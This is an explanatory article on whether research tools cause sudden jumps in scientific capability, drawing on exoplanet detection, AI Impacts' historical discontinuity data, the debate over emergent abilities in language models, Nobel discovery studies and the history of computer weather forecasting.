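# Whether accumulated research tools produce sudden jumps in what science can do

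## What counts as a jump in research capability

Research tools are the instruments, programs, databases and methods that researchers use to produce or check findings. Most improve gradually. A new spectrograph is a little more precise than the last one, a new computer is somewhat faster, and a database gains entries. In some fields, decades of these small gains have let researchers routinely do something nobody could do before. One example is the search for planets around other stars, where the numbers are unusually clear.

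A planet pulls its star slightly to and fro, which shifts the wavelengths of the star's light. A spectrograph spreads light out by wavelength, so it can measure this shift, which gives the star's speed towards or away from the observer. In 1952 Otto Struve proposed using this method to look for massive planets on close orbits. He calculated that a planet ten times as heavy as Jupiter would shift its star's speed by 2 kilometres per second each way, in a passage quoted in *An Update on the Student Exoplanet Programme* (2020). According to *A Compact Spectrograph to Search for Extrasolar Planets* (2013), speed measurements at the time were typically precise to about 1 kilometre per second, which was too coarse to find planets.

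*Radial velocity technique* (2024) reports that Bruce Campbell and Gordon Walker reached a precision of about 13 metres per second in 1979 by placing a cell of hydrogen fluoride gas in the light path as a fixed reference. In 1981 they began to monitor 20 bright stars. According to *Exoplanet Detection Methods* (2012), they found one tentative planet, which other astronomers confirmed only in 2003. In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz found a planet about as heavy as Jupiter that circles the star 51 Pegasi every 4.23 days. It was the first widely accepted planet around a Sun-like star, and more followed quickly. *(More Than) One Thousand TESS Planets!*, a news item from IPAC, an astronomy centre at Caltech, gives a total of 6,445 confirmed planets, 70 of them new that week. Astronomers found many of these with methods other than Struve's.

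Campbell and Walker's spectrograph was already precise enough to detect some giant planets in the early 1980s, so a sudden improvement in spectrographs doesn't explain why Mayor and Queloz's discovery of 51 Pegasi b came in 1995. Part of their contribution was showing that a giant planet can orbit very close to its star. Astronomers then began searching for planets with much shorter orbits.

### Three senses of the word

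A field's research capability is the set of questions it can answer and how quickly and cheaply it can answer them. A jump is an abrupt change in it. The word "jump" covers three different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

A discontinuity is a single advance that achieves at once what would have taken years at the previous rate of progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of the first transatlantic telegraph. Before the cable opened in 1858, the fastest ships took more than a week to carry news between New York and London. The cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours.

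A slope change is a lasting rise in the rate of progress without a sudden jump in the level reached. The greatest light intensity that people could produce grew by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, and then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, largely through lasers. Its doubling time fell from about 139 years to about 13 months. Grace also measured a discontinuity near the turning point, from an argon flash in 1943, but did not judge it to be a clear one.

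A change in kind occurs when a task that no feasible effort could complete becomes routine. The planet search is an example, although recorded spectrograph precision did not jump in 1995.

The classic source in physics for the idea that more of the same can become something different is Anderson (1972), *More Is Different*. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that a scientist could start from those laws and rebuild the rest of science. One of Anderson's examples is a series of molecules. Ammonia, a small pyramid, turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride doing it at a measurable rate, and for a sugar molecule of some 40 atoms the possibility no longer makes sense. The laws stay the same, but chemists need a new description for the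 larger molecules. By analogy, a large supply of some ordinary capacity, such as measurement or calculation, may allow work that nobody could have inferred from a small supply. The change need not be sudden. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out that "different" in Anderson's sense means a new, coarser description that predicts a system without its microscopic detail, and that this requires no abrupt change. Accumulated tools also need not change in kind at any point, since Anderson wrote about matter and allowed that there might be no useful parallel with complex cultural systems.

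### Measuring a discontinuity

A change in kind has no obvious unit of size. A discontinuity does, and the research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed historical trends for sudden progress, counts it in years. AI Impacts (2019) takes the progress since the previous data point, divides it by the average yearly progress of the trend so far, and subtracts the years that actually passed:

size in years = (new value − previous value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

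Suppose a metric has risen by 2 units a year and then gains 30 units in one year. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 15 years, so about 14 years of extra progress came at once. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it amounts to at least ten years of extra progress, and large if it amounts to at least a hundred.

Because elapsed time is subtracted, a metric that stands still for a hundred years and then makes up all the expected progress in a day has a discontinuity of zero. The result also depends on the earlier rate. After a trend of 0.2 units a year, the same gain of 30 units in one year would count as 149 years, so a modest advance in a very slow field can look enormous. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses doublings. If a metric has doubled every two years and then grows 32-fold in one year, it has made five doublings, or ten years of progress, and the discontinuity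 is nine years.

The size of a jump also depends a good deal on which curve the researcher fits to past data. Grace found that the *Great Eastern*, a giant 19th-century steamship, was around 400 years ahead of its time if earlier ship sizes followed a linear or exponential trend, but only about 11 to 13 years ahead if they followed a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards the vertical. AI Impacts therefore calls a jump "robust" only if a researcher judged that it clearly broke from an established trend.

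### How the metric creates or hides a jump

The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. A record of how long it took to send a long report across the Atlantic would therefore show no jump that year.

A single task with many steps produces the same effect. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^50.

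| Success rate per step | Average number of failed steps | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 0.0014% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95.1% |

Raising the per-step success rate p from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts success on the whole task from about 0.5% to about 60%. If p starts at 0.80 and rises by one percentage point a year, the per-step metric stays on its trend throughout, while the whole-task success rate reaches 36% when p is 0.98 and 60% a year later. Against a linear trend of about 2 points a year over the first 18 years, that last gain is a discontinuity of nearly 11 years, enough for AI Impacts' "substantial" class. Against an exponential trend there is no discontinuity, because the success rate has multiplied by between 1.6 and 1.9 every year. Hardly anyone would have noticed the early growth, though, because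 at p = 0.80 the whole task succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, and a test of a thousand attempts would almost certainly record no successes.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

From 2022 onwards, AI researchers argued over much the same arithmetic in language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' trend would not have predicted it. They traced the idea to Anderson's essay. One of their examples was three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was right 1% of the time, one with 13 billion 8%, and one with 175 billion 80%, figures that Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) repeat in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language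 Models*.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that such jumps came from the scoring. The chance of getting one token (a digit or fragment of a word) right may rise smoothly with the size of the model, but the chance of getting L tokens right in a row is roughly that chance to the power L, as in the 50-step calculation with L in place of 50. They acknowledged that the tokens are not independent and used the formula as an approximation.

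"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. When GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems were scored by edit distance, the number of tokens that would have to change to make the answer right, the scores improved smoothly with model size. Under the original strict scoring, but with many more test problems, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match with the target text and a multiple-choice grade that gives one point or none.

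Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring by exact match can hide small improvements that compound. They did not think this was the whole explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

Later work has found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models through training and scored them on two sets of exam questions. Performance stayed at chance until the model's general prediction error fell below a certain level, whether it was measured by accuracy or by either of two continuous scores. Berti and colleagues also object to edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and the answer 2724 is one token away from it but wrong by 7,000. Their survey also includes evidence against sharp jumps. Sun and Wang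 (2025) analysed two sets of publicly ranked models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Averaging over so many different models may hide a jump that a single family of models would show.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, proposed an account that combines elements of both views. They trained hundreds of small models at each size, identical except for their random starting points, and tested whether each could add numbers longer than any in its training data. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that had the skill and one that did not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Researchers usually train only one model per size, so they will see a sudden jump whenever one model lands in the failing cluster and the next in the successful one. The clusters remained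 when the team used a continuous error score. There was also a real threshold size below which no model learned the skill, but it was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) adds a mechanism, based on models of 14 to 410 million parameters with ten training runs per size. Skills such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at random moments in training, earlier on average in the larger models. Each coincided with new attention patterns, which determine how much weight a model gives to each earlier word when it predicts the next one. The team then copied these patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, which produced most of the missing improvement. This is stronger evidence than any curve of scores, though it comes from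 small models and simple skills.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal workings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists checks that a claim of emergence should pass. The jump should persist under other metrics, under different prompts, and when easy and hard problems are analysed separately, and it should have an identifiable mechanism.

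### Whether a pass-or-fail jump is real

Some jumps that disappear when partial credit counts are still real for a person who needs the whole task done. Wei's example in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* is 15 + 23, where the user wants 38 and an answer of 37 gets no credit for being close. In the 50-step task, a researcher at p = 0.90 needs about 194 attempts on average for one success, and has to recognise the success when it comes. At p = 0.99, the average is fewer than two attempts. If each attempt takes a month of work, this improvement is a change in kind, because it turns a project that nobody would fund into an ordinary one.

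Unfinished work often has value because a person can repair the steps that failed, but repair mostly makes the jump happen earlier. Suppose a researcher can fix up to five failed steps out of 50. The task then succeeds about 5% of the time at p = 0.80, 62% at p = 0.90 and 96% at p = 0.95. The success rate still rises steeply, but now when p is in the high eighties instead of the high nineties.

A better objection is that if some underlying score improves smoothly, somebody could in principle have seen the jump coming. Wei accepts that a smooth score that predicted jumps would be very significant, but had seen no substantial evidence of one for exact-match or multiple-choice results. Such a score may be hard to find because, as *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) explains, nobody knows how to divide many real tasks into simpler steps until somebody has solved them. Where the steps are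 known, forecasting is easy. An observer who knew that p, the chance of completing each step, was 0.90 and rising by 0.01 a year could have predicted when the 50-step task would start to succeed more often than it failed, more than eight years in advance. An observer who recorded only finished tasks would have seen just a success rate of half a percent.

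## How often tools have produced jumps in the past

Few fields have a step-by-step score that forecasters could use to predict a jump. Without one, they can still count how often comparable technologies have jumped in the past. AI Impacts made such a count between about 2015 and 2020. It covers technology in general, from pyramids to explosives, and research tools are only a small part of it.

### The AI Impacts investigation

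AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the team started with about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have changed abruptly. People sent these in reply to questions on Facebook and Quora or to claim a bounty, and the researchers found more by searching for images of abrupt graphs. They then looked for a measure with usable historical data. For instance, a tip that fishing hooks had suddenly become stronger could have led them to records of hook strength, spending on hooks or fish caught per hook. The team left about fifty of the suggestions unexamined or unfinished. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially revised in 2020, covers 38 trends from 21 case studies, though Grace gives the number of trends as 37 in one place.

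The team found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years but considered only 20 robust, meaning clear breaks from an established trend. Of the 39 discontinuities of at least 100 years, 14 were robust. Ten events produced those 14, because one event can break several records. For example, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic set records for both passengers and military cargo.

| Event | Measure | Extra years of progress |
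|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
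| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Another five events produced robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years. A further 48 departed from the researchers' best-guess trend by at least 10 years, but the trends were too unclear for the departures to mean much. Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin is in this last group, with a departure of 10 to 25 years.

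The jump closest to laboratory science was in superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Mercury, the first known example, does so below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). From 1911 the record temperature for superconductivity rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year, and physicists understood the standard theory of 1957 to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at around 30 kelvin, and a year later a related ceramic worked at over 90. At the old rate, that second step would have taken about 140 years. By 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin, and AI Impacts puts the new rate of progress at 5.7 kelvin a year.

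Nuclear weapons exceeded the earlier trend in explosive power by far more. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of the same weight of TNT to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. Grace lists several possible reasons: a newly discovered source of energy, a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass of material before it works. The team found no clear jump in the cost of a given explosive effect.

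### What the ten events have in common

The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows a pattern that Grace suspects is common. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liners in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early aeroplanes flew hundreds of feet, and the crossing was 1,600 miles. Over the next sixteen years, aeroplanes gradually gained both range and speed, but the gains in speed didn't affect the transatlantic record until an aeroplane could fly the whole distance. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing, they flew about four times as fast as the best liner.

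Four of the ten events are jumps in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and in each case a new kind of vehicle or cable had to span the whole ocean before its speed counted. Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. By Grace's rough count, 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. If the relationship holds, a jump suggests that more fast progress will follow. Grace presents the relationship as a quick observation that somebody should check.

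The number of discontinuities varied greatly with what the trends measured. Sixteen trends tracked what the team calls product features, such as ship size or building height, which are useful but not the main point of the product. These trends produced 73 of the 88 discontinuities. Eight trends tracked basic physical quantities, such as light intensity and the energy of particles in accelerators, and produced eight discontinuities. A plausible reason is that a rich or determined builder can choose to make one enormous ship. The *Great Eastern*, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its holds, and ran at a loss for years.

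Research instruments fall mostly among the physical quantities. The clearest example, the particle accelerator, has no discontinuity of even ten years on any of the three measures the team tried. The team also found none in the two AI trends it examined, chess ratings and the error rate of image recognition. These results concern how well a machine performs, so they leave open whether physicists could suddenly answer new questions when accelerators reached a certain energy. What an experiment can detect can change abruptly even if energy rises smoothly.

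### The selection problem

AI Impacts found large, robust discontinuities in 32% of the trends it studied, but people had suggested those trends because they thought something abrupt had happened, and the researchers then favoured measures that seemed likely to show it. AI Impacts acknowledges that this skews the collection heavily towards jumps, and treats its rates as a loose upper bound. The list also grew as the search continued. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, published early in the project, mentions two large discontinuities, nuclear weapons and superconductors, while the later count is ten. Grace came to think jumps were more common than she had thought, partly because the team found many where it was not looking for them.

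Measuring jumps in years of progress introduces a bias in the other direction, against technologies that improve quickly. A technology that doubles every two years would have to improve about a million billion times at once, or fifty doublings, to jump a century ahead. Almost no modern technology can do that. Seven of the nine robust events since 1900 happened by 1960, and this bias may explain that pattern as much as any real decline in jumps.

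Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's pages on the history of technology, read up on each, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the 19 discontinuities big, which is 24% of the list. Assuming that a third of these 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter checks, he estimated that 4 in 50 technologies, or roughly one in ten, have a big jump over their lifetime. For technologies that do jump, he estimated the chance at about 1% a year, because the first big jump came on average 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later.

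The method has obvious weaknesses. Sempere made the judgements alone and quickly, mostly from encyclopaedia articles, and warned that his own interest in jumps might have led him to see too many. The one-third survival rate is an assumption, and it affects the estimate more than anything else. Even if every judgement were right, 4 cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 19%. The list also leaves out the thousands of technologies that improved steadily in obscurity or failed, because Wikipedia's editors write about the ones that mattered.

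A researcher from AI Impacts raised a different difficulty, which is that the list's entries range from categories as broad as robotics to ones as narrow as condoms. A broad category contains many technologies, so it is more likely to contain a jump, even if jumps are rare in any one of them. Sempere checked this against his data and found big discontinuities in 24% of both the broad and the narrow categories, though medium-sized ones were more common in the broad group. The two projects also disagree over particular cases. Sempere thought it absurd that the fall in book prices after the printing press did not count as large and robust. Grace's reason was that prices had fallen about as sharply not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment.

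### Krauss's count of discoveries

Technology in general is only indirectly related to research capability. Alexander Krauss, of the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, instead started with discoveries and examined the tools used to make them. *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) covers 761 major discoveries, including all 533 that won a science Nobel between 1901 and 2022. The other 228 come from seven books that list the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries. For each discovery, Krauss used the main publication to record whether the researchers had observed, experimented and tested a hypothesis, and which methods and instruments they had used.

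All three elements of the textbook scientific method were present in 71% of the discoveries, while every Nobel discovery used what Krauss calls a sophisticated method or instrument. The Nobel result is unsurprising because his definition is so broad. It includes mathematics and statistics, and statistical methods alone appear in 62% of the sample. It also includes Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes, which involved no observation or experiment.

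Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, counts a discovery as relying on a new method or tool if the tool was recent and the researchers were the first to apply it to the problem. The publisher's description of his book on AbeBooks states that new methods or instruments triggered all of the more than 750 discoveries. According to a summary of the research on the careers site AcademicJobs, the discoverers built the tool themselves in 25% of the Nobel discoveries and took it from somebody else in 47%, while in the other 28% the tool was the discovery. The summary also reports that the delay between tool and discovery averaged 30 years in the 1800s, and that 51% of discoveries since 1975 came within four years of the tool.

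Over a quarter of the Nobel discoveries depended on a new tool by definition, because the committee gave the prize for the tool. For the rest, the link to new tools comes partly from the coding rule, since major discoveries usually involve doing something for the first time and most laboratories use fairly recent equipment.

Some cases fit the strong reading well. Before 2015 no detector was sensitive enough to register gravitational waves. The LIGO detectors could measure a change in distance one ten-thousandth the width of a proton, and they registered a wave in the year their upgrade was ready. Probably no one could have made that observation without them.

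### Whether the tools caused the discoveries

*Predictable serendipity* (2026), based on the same set of discoveries, argues that even lucky finds mostly follow from a powerful new tool, and that other researchers with the same tool could have made them. Its examples include the spectrograph that Mayor and Queloz used in 1995 to find the first planet outside the solar system. Campbell and Walker's spectrograph was already precise enough more than a decade earlier. A dataset that records only the 1995 instrument leaves this out, so the discovery appears to have promptly followed a new tool.

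This is a general gap in the data, which start from successes. Suppose a field gains 1,000 new tools in a decade and makes 50 major discoveries, each using a different new tool. Every discovery depended on a new tool, but only 5% of the new tools led to one. To estimate that share, researchers would need a list of tools drawn up without regard to what they led to. Krauss examines ten central tools in detail, including the centrifuge, the laser and the electron microscope, but he selected them because they led to the most Nobel discoveries. He reports that their inventors were often young and that most of the tools cost less than $1,000 to develop, in today's money. But he compares them only with other prizewinning discoveries, so the figures cannot show whether cheap tools by young inventors usually succeed.

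The shrinking delay has a similar problem. Suppose tools reached a field at random, on average every *m* years, and had no effect at all on when discoveries happened. The share of discoveries that fell within *t* years of the latest tool would still be:

share = 1 − e^(−t/m)

If a relevant tool appeared every 5.6 years, 51% of discoveries would come within four years of one. If one appeared every 30 years, the average delay would be 30 years. Both figures that AcademicJobs reports could therefore arise because scientists now make tools more often. They probably do. In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) analysed more than 3 million articles and describe methods as a central pillar of progress alongside theory and experiment. AcademicJobs also mentions regressions and quasi-experimental comparisons as evidence of causation, but the models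 it describes explain at most a quarter of the variation.

A tool can also exist for years before a field uses it. According to *How nobel-prize breakthroughs in economics emerge and the field's influential empirical methods* (2024), randomised trials, natural experiments and several other main methods of modern economics were used in fields such as public health before economists adopted them.

### Tools or concepts

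Historians and philosophers debated this question long before anyone coded Nobel papers. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles within a paradigm, a shared set of ideas, standards and techniques. A revolution happens when they replace that paradigm with an incompatible one. In this view, better instruments are part of ordinary puzzle-solving because they add precision within a paradigm.

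Peter Galison's 1997 history of twentieth-century physics focused on instruments, and the physicist Freeman Dyson drew a general thesis from it. In a talk excerpted in Rickard's *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*, Dyson said that revolutions are "more often driven by new tools than by new concepts". He also complained that Kuhn had generalised from a single case, the quantum mechanics of the 1920s. That is unfair to Kuhn, who also wrote about Copernicus and Lavoisier, but good examples support Dyson's thesis. An essay from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings describes one, Isidor Rabi's experiments on magnetic resonance. Other physicists refined these experiments, which gave chemists nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy, now one of their two most important methods.

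The philosopher John Bickle had called tool development the key to real revolutions in neuroscience. The neuroscientist David Parker tested this claim against five changes of view in the field and found none that a tool had directly caused. In one typical case, the dispute over whether the nervous system consists of separate cells, both sides used the same stain. Camillo Golgi, who invented it, saw a continuous network, while Santiago Ramón y Cajal saw individual neurons. Parker attributes Cajal's success to his choice of simpler and younger tissue, where the anatomy was easier to see.

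Parker's most telling case is the growth of new neurons in adult brains. Joseph Altman found evidence of it in rats and cats in the 1960s using a radioactive label for newly made DNA, and Michael Kaplan supported the finding in the 1970s with the same label and an electron microscope. The claim that adult brains grow no new neurons nevertheless remained in textbooks. Neuroscientists accepted the finding only after studies of songbirds in the 1980s and new experiments in the 1990s. The 1990s experiments used an easier and faster label, along with better markers to tell neurons from other cells, so someone defending the importance of tools could argue that the technique had only then become good enough. Parker replies that the earlier evidence was similar and the field had been unwilling to consider it.

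Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the outcome. Parker follows Kuhn in requiring a change of concepts, and he points out that optogenetics, a technique for controlling nerve cells with light, has so far mostly tested ideas that neuroscientists already held. Edward Boyden, who helped develop it, agrees that it has not produced a major paradigm shift. Yet researchers have used it to create a false memory in a mouse, which nobody could do before. By the definition of research capability used here, that is a good candidate for a change in kind even if no concepts changed, so Dyson and Parker could both be right about optogenetics.

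Prize lists are unlikely to settle how often tools have produced jumps, because a discovery that needed both an instrument and an idea will be included whether one counts tools or ideas. Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, reviewed 53 years of Nobel-winning discoveries in physics and found that they accord with a basic premise of Kuhn's account of discovery. Krauss finds tools behind the prizes in every science, including physics.

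### Applying the record to a new technology

These figures give a rough starting point for judging a new technology when nothing else is known about it. AI Impacts found about 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per trend per year. At that rate, a given trend has about a 3% chance of at least one during a thirty-year career, and the rate comes from trends that people had picked because they looked abrupt. Sempere's one in ten covers a technology's whole lifetime. Both numbers are small, but the large jumps that did happen supplied, on average, 14% of all the progress in a trend. Neither figure covers changes in kind that leave the measured trend smooth, and these may be more common in research.

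The historical record is a poor guide to which technologies will produce jumps, and a technology's fame does not help much. Penicillin produced no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths, and AI Impacts tentatively concluded that its main advantage over the previous drug was that patients found it far less terrible to take. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, which is faster growth rather than a sudden jump. In superconductivity, experts had a respected theory that seemed to rule out the jump that occurred.

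Dates are even harder to predict, with one partial exception. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must reach about 7,000 knots, more than twenty times the speed of the fastest transatlantic aircraft of 1945. Rockets were also gaining speed faster than aeroplanes. As Grace points out, anyone who followed both trends could have predicted that the transatlantic speed record would jump once rockets had the range, and estimated the size of the jump from the physics alone.

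## Computers and the speed at which a calculation becomes useful

Computing speed can produce the same kind of jump as a rocket's range. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is no help to a sailor if the computer finishes it the day after tomorrow. The warning that a forecast gives is the period it covers minus the time it takes to calculate:

warning = forecast period − (amount of calculation ÷ computing speed)

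The table follows a 24-hour forecast that takes ten days to calculate on the first machine, while computers double in speed every two years.

| Year | Time to calculate | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 hours | none |
| 2 | 120 hours | none |
| 4 | 60 hours | none |
| 6 | 30 hours | none |
| 8 | 15 hours | 9 hours |
| 10 | 7.5 hours | 16.5 hours |
| 12 | 3.75 hours | 20.25 hours |

For the first six years, computers get steadily faster but the forecast still arrives too late. By year 10, it gives more than 16 hours' warning. Later doublings in speed add little, because a 24-hour forecast can't give more than 24 hours' warning. The warning becomes positive at a threshold speed, which a meteorologist had roughly worked out decades before a computer reached it.

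### Richardson's hand calculation

Around 1900 the American Cleveland Abbe and the Norwegian Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed treating weather forecasting as a problem in physics. *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* (Lynch, 2007) reports that Bjerknes listed seven quantities that describe the atmosphere, including pressure, temperature and wind, and seven equations for how they change. He couldn't solve the equations numerically, so he worked with charts. British forecasters of the time used an index of old weather maps to find days that resembled the current one.

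The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson turned the equations into arithmetic. His method describes the atmosphere by numbers at the points of a grid, calculates how each number will change over a few hours, and repeats the calculation from the new values. He worked through one example by hand while serving as an ambulance driver in France during the First World War, using observations from 20 May 1910. For a point in central Europe, he calculated that surface pressure, which is normally about 1,013 hectopascals at sea level, would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours. The measured pressure had hardly changed.

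Lynch later programmed a computer to follow Richardson's method and got 145.4 hectopascals, so the arithmetic was sound, and a faster computer would only have given Richardson the same wrong answer sooner. The error came from the starting data, in which the recorded winds and pressures did not quite fit together. In the equations, this mismatch produced large, fast waves. When Lynch filtered these waves out of the starting data, the calculated change fell to −0.9 hectopascals.

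Richardson also estimated how many people his method would need. In Richardson (1922), *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, "computer" still means a person who calculates. He reckoned that 32 computers could just keep pace with the weather at two points. Using grid squares 200 kilometres wide, and leaving out most of the tropics because he thought the weather there was often known in advance, he counted 2,000 columns of air and so 64,000 people. He imagined them in a round hall painted as a map of the world, where the man in charge would shine a blue light on any region that was falling behind.

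The figure was too low. Lynch (1993), in *Richardson's Forecast-factory*, points out that covering the globe with a grid of this kind takes 6,400 pairs of columns, with one column in each pair for pressure and one for wind, and therefore 204,800 people. That many people would only keep pace with the weather. Calculating five times faster than the weather would take over a million.

### The first computer forecasts

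In 1946 the mathematician John von Neumann, who was having a computer built in Princeton, won US Navy funding to try weather prediction on it. Jule Charney led the meteorologists from 1948. Richardson's equations still required too much computation. Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann (1950) explain in *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* that errors grow out of control unless the time step is short compared with the time a wave takes to cross one grid square. The fast waves travel at about 300 metres a second, so each step could cover at most about 15 minutes, and a 24-hour forecast would need nearly a hundred steps.

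Charney had derived simpler equations that leave out these waves, which had ruined Richardson's forecast. The team could then use time steps of up to three hours, which cut the number of steps about twelvefold without any improvement in the computer. But the model was crude, treating the atmosphere as a single layer.

The Princeton computer was late, so the team borrowed ENIAC, a US Army electronic computer. In March and April 1950 five meteorologists worked on it day and night for 33 days. They made four 24-hour forecasts for days in January and February 1949. The four forecasts required about a million multiplications and divisions and 100,000 punched cards. Each forecast took about 24 hours, much of it spent sorting and copying cards. Charney and colleagues thought a practised team could make one in half the time.

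The team that ran the ENIAC weather forecasts judged the first "uniformly poor" and two of the others fairly good. Lynch (2008), in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, scored all four against a modern reconstruction of the weather on those days. A forecast of no change would have had a smaller average error than ENIAC's in three of the four cases. But ENIAC's forecasts were clearly better in three cases on a score that compares how steeply the predicted and observed patterns slope, which matters more for the wind.

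The forecasts took a full day to compute, but this didn't matter for the research because the weather was already a year old. They showed that a single-layer model could predict the broad flow of the atmosphere, and a computer half as fast could have shown the same. Once forecasters wanted to use the results, they needed them before the weather arrived. Charney later recalled that within two years the Princeton machine could make the same prediction in five minutes, nearly 300 times as fast.

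Sweden was the first country to use a computer to forecast weather before it happened. Its computer BESK completed a forecast about 90 minutes ahead of the weather, according to *Calling computers names in Swedish* (Fleming, 2017). Fleming dates this to March 1953, but *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) puts the first real-time forecasts in 1954. In December 1954, the Swedish air force began routine forecasts for the North Atlantic three times a week, according to History of Information's *The Royal Swedish Air Force Weather Service Computes the First Routine Real-Time*.

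The American weather services installed a fast enough computer, an IBM 701, in March 1955 and were issuing computer forecasts twice a day by the middle of the year. NOAA's *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction* describes these as no competition for forecasts made by hand. The Americans had chosen a more realistic model with three layers. According to NOAA's *Our History*, forecasters got useful results only in 1958, after the team had gone back to an improved single-layer model, automated the preparation of starting data and installed a faster computer. The British weather service thought single-layer models inadequate, never used one, and had no operational computer forecast until the end of 1965. Countries with access to similar computers began producing useful forecasts as much as a decade apart, largely because they chose different models.

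### A day per decade

Once forecasts arrived in time to be useful, they improved slowly and steadily. Bauer and colleagues found that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had gained about one day per decade, so that a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. The American record, which goes back to the 1950s, shows a similar rate of improvement. 72-hour forecasts took 15 years to become as good as 36-hour forecasts had been. The Irish Times' *Talking about the weather* compares today's one-week forecast to a typical three-day forecast in 1980.

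By 2006 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which produces global forecasts for its member states, had computers about ten billion times as fast as ENIAC. The grid points in its model were 25 kilometres apart on 91 levels, compared with 736 kilometres apart on one level in the ENIAC forecast. The model tracked about 300 million numbers, up from about 300 on ENIAC. The centre also used the added speed for shorter time steps and for modelling processes such as radiation and cloud formation.

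The gains came from more than computer speed. Bauer and colleagues credit three main improvements: better treatment of processes too small for the grid, better ways to work out the starting state, and ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting points that show how uncertain the result is. Satellites supplied much of the data. One method of combining observations over time with a forecast model took more than ten years to develop, and ECMWF began using it in 1997. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which has few weather stations, then caught up with those for the northern hemisphere. This marked change in one region was one of many gains on the global curves.

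### Forecasts from past weather

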